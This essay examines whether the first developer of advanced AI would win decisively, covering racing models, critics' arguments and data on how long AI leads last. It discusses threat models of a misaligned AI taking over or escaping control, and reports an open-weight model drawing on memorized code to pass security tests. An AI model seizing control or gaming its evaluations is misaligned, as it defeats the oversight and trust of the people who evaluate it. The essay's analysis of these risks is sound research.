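The case for AI safety does not rest only on the assumption that the first to build advanced AI wins. Some safety advocates have made almost exactly that assumption, but several of the dangers they warn about could arise without a winner, so people who expect slower progress still have reason to take the subject seriously. Many of the people who now rely on the idea of a winner want AI to move faster.

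### Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to spread the argument. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would enable an AI, or the project behind it, to "achieve complete world domination". A project that used such an advantage could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. A singleton might rule harshly or do little except prevent disasters.

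Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's reasoning that the important factor is the gap between the leading project and the next one. Leaders in earlier technological contests were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI takes decades to go from human level to superintelligence, a gap of that size matters little, because the runner-up reaches every stage soon after the leader. If it takes a week, the leader may finish before anyone else begins. Even a rival that has already begun could be far behind at the crucial moment if progress keeps accelerating. The gap would narrow if ideas leaked or a government confiscated the leader's winnings.

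One reader asked why a rival watching closely couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that code written for one project's computers might not suit another's. Grace pointed out that a very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone a strategic advantage. Copies of one AI might do more useful work than all of humanity and still serve thousands of owners with different aims, as new technology usually does.

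In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a decisive advantage was unlikely. He reasoned that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the world usually overtakes it. The group also tends to earn more by selling the technology than by hiding it. Christiano concluded that anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner has to show why AI is unusual. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could produce one, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. So people who worked on AI safety already disagreed in 2014 about whether there would be a single winner, and Christiano kept working on it despite his doubts.

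### A race in which cutting corners pays

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea of a race with one winner into a small mathematical model. It works as follows:

- A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first advanced AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
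- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity and runs from 0 (teams don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

If µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

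The calculation is shortest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

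If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everybody knows everything, the best team always wins and sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A close race is then the most dangerous kind. Putting µ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
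|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and so do more teams in most circumstances. To their surprise, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams can help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to be so weak that it takes large risks. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

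Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. They don't try to prove it, so their model isn't evidence that the first to build advanced AI will win. The model describes how safety changes if teams believe this. If a team expected to catch up soon after a rival's success, it would have little reason to mind losing, so its *e* would be low and it would cut fewer corners. But a team that believed the winner would take everything would cut just as many corners if it was wrong as if it was right.

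The model is also more optimistic than many safety advocates. In it, a team without rivals would take every precaution and nothing would go wrong, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think even a careful team would fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, gives racing a smaller role. It lists racing among the "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers worse, and counts ordinary commercial rewards such as market share, talent and the chance to set industry standards among the reasons for haste. Companies can skimp on safety for those rewards even if no one is in a position to rule the world.

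### From a lead to domination

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same steady rate. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the rival (2 to the power 4/12). If it doubles every 4 months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 16 times as capable. Bostrom was right that the same head start gives a larger advantage when progress is faster.

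Being 16 times as capable is still a long way from dominating the world. The argument also depends on the premise that the leader can turn its capability into power over everyone else before they copy it, unite against it or attack its data centres. The leader's size matters too. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars to spend would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even if capability doubled every month and translated directly into productivity, that would take a lead of more than 13 months. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump, which would take between six and seven months, so a four-month lead would be too short for either.

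*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power so fast that rivals couldn't keep up, and it would have to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from credibly threatening to retaliate. Some analysts worry that AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The political scientist James Fearon thinks such plans could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

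Both sides cite historical examples. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven away everyone who tried to make contact. Some members of Grace's reading group preferred the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and local allies were largely responsible for those conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

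The North Sentinel example is weaker than it looks. Modern states could easily conquer the island if they didn't care how many islanders they killed. They leave it alone because they do care, and because they would gain almost nothing. Mateusz allows for this by asking whether a country could impose its will at an "acceptable moral cost". That is a sensible question about the United States, but a misaligned AI might accept any moral cost.

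A decisive lead might also come without a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) adopted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single project would be able to dominate the world. In his reading of history, a great power with a thirty-year lead could have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years.

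Kokotajlo argues that a project could get so far ahead through secrecy. Suppose the leading project makes 11 discoveries a month and hides them, its closest rival makes 10 and hides them, and the rest of the world makes 100 and publishes them all. The leader makes less than a tenth of the discoveries but can use more of them than anyone else, because it has everyone's published work as well as its own secrets, and its lead grows every month. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because people and institutions will still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

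With these invented figures, however, the leader has 1,332 discoveries after a year and its closest rival has 1,320, a difference of about 1%. Secrecy makes the lead grow, but it would become large only if the leader's discoveries sped up its research. Kokotajlo also makes a slip in his closing scenario by equating a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed is 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. He presented the post as an argument by analogy and said he was not very confident in it. The post does show that people can reject fast takeoff and still fear a single winner, provided they also expect good secrecy and very rapid progress.

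### Doubts that there is anything to win

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks people who talk about an AI race rarely notice they are assuming that the first to build advanced AI wins. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he offers electricity, cars and computers as counterexamples. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it didn't give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country has it. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either had them or didn't. He compares AI to the stealth bomber because a country that is two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up by stealing the technology.

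Alexander thinks there would be a race to win only if AI improved itself so quickly that China could be six months ahead one evening and have fusion power and starships the next morning. But nobody would then have time to debug the system at one level before it reached the next, so he thinks it would almost certainly escape control. He therefore accuses opponents of caution of inconsistency, saying they treat AI as an ordinary technology when asked about safety but as a race the country must win when somebody suggests a delay.

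This is a good reply to people who use both arguments, but it doesn't cover every case between electricity and starships. A country might gain a large advantage over several years, as Kokotajlo suggests, and have time to test its systems along the way. Alexander also worries very little about who controls the world after such a takeoff. He reasons that there would be so much wealth that anyone who wasn't actively sadistic would let others enjoy it, and that rulers put people in camps because they fear revolt, which would no longer be a threat. Safety advocates who worry about concentrated power are unlikely to find this reassuring, since everyone would depend on the goodwill of a ruler they couldn't remove.

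Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject fast takeoff altogether in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Mistakes slow adoption further when lives are at stake. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

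These are strong reasons to doubt that an AI company could take over the economy in a month. They apply less well to a developer that uses its own AI to do research, or to a criminal who uses it for hacking, because neither has to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. This holds only if a system can't do serious harm inside the company that built it. They also describe what they see as the median outcome without giving probabilities, so someone could agree that AI will probably resemble electricity and still worry about a one-in-twenty chance that it won't. Their best argument against acting on that worry is that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society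 resilient to many kinds of failure.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks a radical form of lock-in, in which some group's values rule forever, is plausible but unlikely, because cultural and evolutionary pressures will keep changing values even if developers learn to align AI. He argues that no civilization has ever had much central control over its culture. The usual counterargument is that this could change once rulers, or digital minds that serve them, no longer die. Barnett also raises an objection that safety advocates seldom discuss, which is that delay might increase the danger. He suspects that another century of alignment research would make it slightly easier to fix values in place, and he leans against trying to do so because it could restrict innovation and let institutions decay. If he is right, people who fear lock-in have a reason to hurry, though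 he says the effect is small and he is unsure about it.

The critics' account of AI safety also has some support from inside the field. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worried that the classic stories often involve a massive jump in the abilities of a single system, with little reason to expect one. If progress is gradual, people will probably see minor failures before catastrophic ones and have time to build institutions. Garfinkel didn't think this solved the problem, because people have seen climate change coming for decades and haven't done enough about it. He still supported expanding work on AI safety, but he thought many newer arguments existed only as blog posts and weren't yet strong enough to justify moving so many careers and so much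 money.

### Three different claims

People who argue about whether "the first AI decides everything" are often arguing about three separate claims:

- **A decisive lead:** one party will get so far ahead that it can dominate the rest.
- **An irreversible failure:** somebody could make a mistake with AI that nobody can afterwards put right. The first developer might make it, or the fifth.
- **Sensitivity to early choices:** what people build and decide now will affect where things end up, even if no one wins and nothing terrible happens.

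Each claim can be true while the others are false. An AI that destroyed civilization and itself would have caused an irreversible failure without dominating anyone. Mateusz makes the related point that AI might be able to wreck human civilization and still be useless for reliably shifting the balance of power between countries in one side's favour. The table shows which claims various arguments about AI depend on.

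| Argument | Does it need a decisive lead? | Does it need an irreversible failure? | Does it need sensitivity to early choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | Only if one system acts alone | Yes | No |
| Someone misuses AI to cause mass deaths | No | Only for human extinction or permanent collapse | No |
| Humans gradually lose influence | No | Yes, though it comes slowly | Yes |
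| A small group seizes power with AI's help | Yes, but a lead over opponents at home could be enough | Only if nobody could ever remove the group | No |
| Grace's case for care without extinction risk | No | No | Yes |
| A country must beat its rivals to superintelligence | Yes | Yes, because the rival's victory has to be permanent | Yes |

The scenario closest to what critics describe is the one Bostrom made famous, in which a single misaligned system takes over. But a takeover could also involve many systems from several companies, none far ahead of the others. The danger would then come from how similar the systems were, or how well they cooperated, and a rival company's AI would offer no protection.

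The risk of misuse doesn't depend on one developer winning. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one, and the danger grows as more people get access to such models. If critics show that leads in AI are brief, they weaken the fear of a single winner but give more reason to worry about misuse, because dangerous abilities will then spread sooner.

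*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that requires neither a malicious actor nor a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems slowly take over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Companies that insist on human workers will lose to those that don't, and a state that gets its revenue from machines can neglect its citizens and still fund itself. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for instance when companies use AI-generated wealth to influence politics. By the time most people object, they may have too little power to reverse these changes.

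This argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, but it is vulnerable to Garfinkel's point that slow change gives people time to react. People who still have votes and property could use them to protect their position, as workers and citizens have done before. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that competition would defeat those efforts everywhere, and so far their case is mostly theoretical.

Grace's own argument assumes even less. On the AI Impacts blog, she writes that she would favour a lot of care over maximum speed even if there were no risk of extinction, because the systems people build now will shape the next ones. She would expect events to unfold very differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a copy of a human brain running on a computer rather than something like GPT. She pictures humanity on a plateau from which it could climb many different hills, and thinks people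 who want maximum speed are asking everyone to take the first path they come across. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly uses "forks in the road" to describe decisions such as how to treat digital minds or divide resources in space, and adds that rapid progress would leave little time for trial and error.

Sensitivity to early choices is ordinary path dependence, like that of the typewriter keyboard, so Liebowitz and Margolis's test applies to it. Grace would have to say which hill is better and how anybody could know that in advance. She doesn't, and it would be hard to do. Her argument supports looking around before choosing, but it doesn't show which path a government should forbid. Someone like Postrel could also use it against her by saying that people find better hills by exploring many at once, which is difficult under central control.

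None of the three claims leads directly to extreme measures. Two people who expect a decisive lead may disagree about whether everyone must stop or their own country must win. A permanent worldwide ban would be such a heavy burden that justifying it would require both a substantial chance of irreversible failure and good reason to think the ban would work. Testing models before release or protecting them from theft is a much smaller burden, and ordinary misuse is reason enough to consider it. The critics' objection succeeds against an advocate who defends a drastic measure only by arguing that there will be one winner. Critics of the wider case for AI safety would do better to challenge the claim that a failure could be irreversible, because the gravest warnings depend on that claim far more than on anyone's lead.

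### The same assumption among people who want speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the winner-takes-all premise bluntly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and concludes that the United States must win. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar claim by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

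*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the Peking University law professor Abiri (2025), describes how the belief that the first to build advanced AI wins leads to the sacrifice of safety rules, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want their country to reach the most advanced AI first and secure its lead before treaties or norms can erode it. They accept some danger in the meantime because they expect to write the rules later from a position of strength, an attitude Abiri sums up as "win first, tidy up later". Apart from what it sacrifices, this argument from path dependence has the same structure as the one critics attribute to safety advocates: an early lead will last, so the present moment justifies sacrifices that would otherwise be unacceptable.

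Abiri finds a similar attitude in Beijing. Xi Jinping has told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. When China issued its rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

His main reply is that the lead won't last, because AI is largely software and rivals catch up within months. He warns that a country that gives up its safeguards for a temporary advantage may end up with neither. He also denies that good rules slow innovation much, and argues that weaker oversight makes a country less secure because dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, including its enemies.

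When Abiri turns to AGI, he describes countries as racing to be the first to push "a button we cannot un-push". This is consistent with his denial that being first brings a lasting advantage, because a country that is ahead for only three months could still cause an irreversible failure by releasing something that nobody can recall. But he goes too far in claiming that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that people can't control. Nobody knows how hard such a system would be to control, and a company might take precautions without any law requiring them.

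Katzke and Futerman take a different approach and accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. Suppose that superintelligence really would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. Three dangers follow:

- **War:** China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption, the second is hardly possible at the necessary scale, and the third means that American victory is far from certain.
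- **Loss of control:** An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it. It could provide a decisive advantage only by improving extremely quickly, and very quick improvement is when control is hardest.
- **Concentrated power:** Whoever controlled such a system could ignore courts, elections and Congress, so a race to protect democracy might end it at home.

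Katzke and Futerman conclude that a government that believes the first to build advanced AI wins has good reason to fear a race to build it. Their argument is strongest on war, where it relies almost entirely on assumptions the racers already hold. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a racer who is confident about alignment can accept their reasoning and keep racing. Rejecting the assumptions doesn't make a race safe either. Mateusz describes a race in which both countries pursue a decisive advantage that doesn't exist and end up in something like the Cold War, heavily armed and with neither able to win.

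Advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing increases several risks for the racer as well, that its advocates may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

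An invented game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the choice between these views can depend on the risk of disaster. Two developers must each decide once and for all between working safely and cutting corners. If both work safely, each can expect 59 points. If only one cuts corners, it can expect 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, and the safe one gets 5.4. If both cut corners, each can expect 68 points multiplied by that chance. When the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, each developer can expect more points from cutting corners, whatever the other does. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 92.1%, both work safely even if they don't trust each other.

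The percentages depend entirely on the invented points and are not estimates about AI. But they show why two governments could see the same race and disagree about whether an agreement is possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, has similar results. Greater danger, faster safety research and more concern for the future all make it easier for the companies to slow down together. Yet even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can advance, the companies could still race.

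In a trust dilemma, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, conditions that have helped inspectors enforce earlier arms agreements. This expectation is the least convincing part of their case, because the companies closest to building such a system also sell chatbots and coding tools to the public, and they use much the same chips and data centres for both.

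## How long have leads in AI lasted?

Since early 2024, the typical top-scoring AI model has kept first place for about seven weeks, and models that anyone can download have matched the leader's scores roughly three to seven months later. These figures count against the idea that whoever gets ahead first stays ahead. However, they mostly cover models that companies chose to release, in years when people did most of the research, and both conditions are changing.

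### First place

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

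Epoch tracks the leading model rather than the leading company, so the lead changed companies fewer than seventeen times. When o1 took the lead, it replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro passed its GPT-5 by half a point, though Epoch's margin of error on each of those scores spans nine or ten points.

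Epoch also recalculates its scores as new results arrive, which can change close rankings. Its May 2026 data showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro taking first place on its release that February. In the June data, the model's score was 1.5 points lower, and it was no longer shown as having led at any time. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch's table of leads has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

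In June 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored too close together on the index to tell which was ahead. Near-ties like this are better evidence than the number of lead changes, because Bostrom's argument depends on the size of the lead.

### How far behind are the followers?

A second way to measure a lead is by how long an ability takes to reach everyone. Researchers do this by looking at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better than it. To judge this, Epoch re-estimated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and treated the two models as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

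The average lag was four months on that generous test, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

The most recent figures are from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and asked when a public closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out:

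| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

There is no steady trend in these numbers. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the average lag of open-weight models across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. For this reason, Dborin didn't take seriously his own forecast that open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December, which he made by extending a straight line through the shrinking gap on one popular index.

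Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by a single set of tests, since each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Once the leaders score near the maximum on a test, followers are bound to close the gap on it, even if the leaders have moved on to harder tasks.

The lag seems somewhat longer in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for cyber tasks, based on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model from February, and on longer exercises in simulated networks it matched one from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI,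 found GLM-5.2 still "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate in its title on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorized code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, which is a reason to distrust the scores of both kinds of model.

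Abiri compares countries, using Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a test of competition mathematics. Part of the narrowing on these two tests must be the ceiling effect Cloutier and colleagues warn about, because by then the best models got most answers right on both. Chatbot Arena votes have no such ceiling, but people may not notice which of two good answers is better.

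Many buyers stop caring how far a model lags behind the best once it is good enough. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, places the first closed models to meet that standard in November 2025 and the first open-weight ones between April and July 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. A lead of a few months seems unlikely to turn into permanent control of a market whose customers switch this easily.

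### How rivals catch up

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, that leads in AI are short because knowledge spreads easily. Companies publish some of it. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it in a 2017 paper. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Open-weight releases also spread knowledge. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

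Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers, without access to the rival's parameters or training data. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and told GPT-4's jokes. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

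Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors put their effort into it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. They expect espionage to strengthen this effect in a serious race between states, because AI models sit in networked data centres that are easier to break into than a nuclear weapons laboratory.

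Leads in some technologies have lasted for decades. Examples include stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Both depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that engineers can't pick up from a paper. AI methods are easier to copy, but the best AI systems also need huge numbers of those chips, so AI has something in common both with technologies that are easy to copy and with those in which leads last.

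Distillation has a limit that Arbel and Tokson don't discuss. A model trained to imitate another usually ends up close to its teacher's level, so distillation explains how followers stay near the front better than it explains how they overtake the leader. It also requires sending questions to the teacher, which outsiders can't do if a company keeps its best model to itself.

### Why the next lead could last longer

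Computing power is much more concentrated than knowledge. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He argues that the performance gap narrowed anyway, partly because running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. The price fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

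This advantage may have begun to matter more. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late 2026, describes tighter American rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also strengthened their defences against distillation. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. The forecast relies partly on unconfirmed reports and assumes that Chinese companies, which have found ways around restrictions before, won't do so again.

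The companies in front also withhold some of their strongest models or restrict who can use them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations that defend software, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but it didn't keep the ability exclusive for long. The true lag was longer than five months, however, since Anthropic had a working model before it announced one. Measurements based on public releases miss this period entirely. (The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 work the other way, by giving followers time to close up.)

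The most important change is that AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents finish the company's research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to the process.

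Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic made these ratings itself. It also found no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger because agents can also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done, but a company can automate much of its research before its overall pace doubles.

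Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In a weak loop, a 10% improvement in AI might speed up research enough to bring a further 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, until the gains total 20% and the process stops. If each improvement brought another at least as large, the loop would sustain itself until something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, held it back.

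A stronger loop would favour whoever has the most computing power. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, and a tenth of its researchers used $23,000 worth or more. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A poorer rival could copy OpenAI's published methods but couldn't afford research on this scale or use OpenAI's unreleased models.

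### A short lag can hide a large gap

Measuring a lead in months can mislead, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 161 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lag equals 8 points, which is also the average gap Epoch measured between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. If progress became ten times as fast and followers stayed six months behind, the gap would grow to 80 points, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

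Whether an advantage lasts also depends on how capabilities grow. The table compares two developers who follow exactly the same path six months apart, and shows how many times as capable the leader is under three invented growth patterns.

| Months since the leader started | Gains its starting level again each year | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on |
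|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 18 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 4.8 |

The leader's advantage fades with steady gains and stays the same with steady doubling. It keeps growing only if each doubling comes sooner than the last, and that pattern could turn a fixed head start of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage. The pattern can't continue forever, since in this example the doublings would take no time at all by month 24.

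Arbel and Tokson expect steadier gains even if AI improves itself. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that an AI developer typically has to multiply its computing power for each equal gain in performance. They think hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will be the final limits, and China may have the advantage in some of these. Their reasoning is plausible, but it depends on those limits taking effect before the leader has gained much. Past results can't show whether they will, because no company has yet had a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement.

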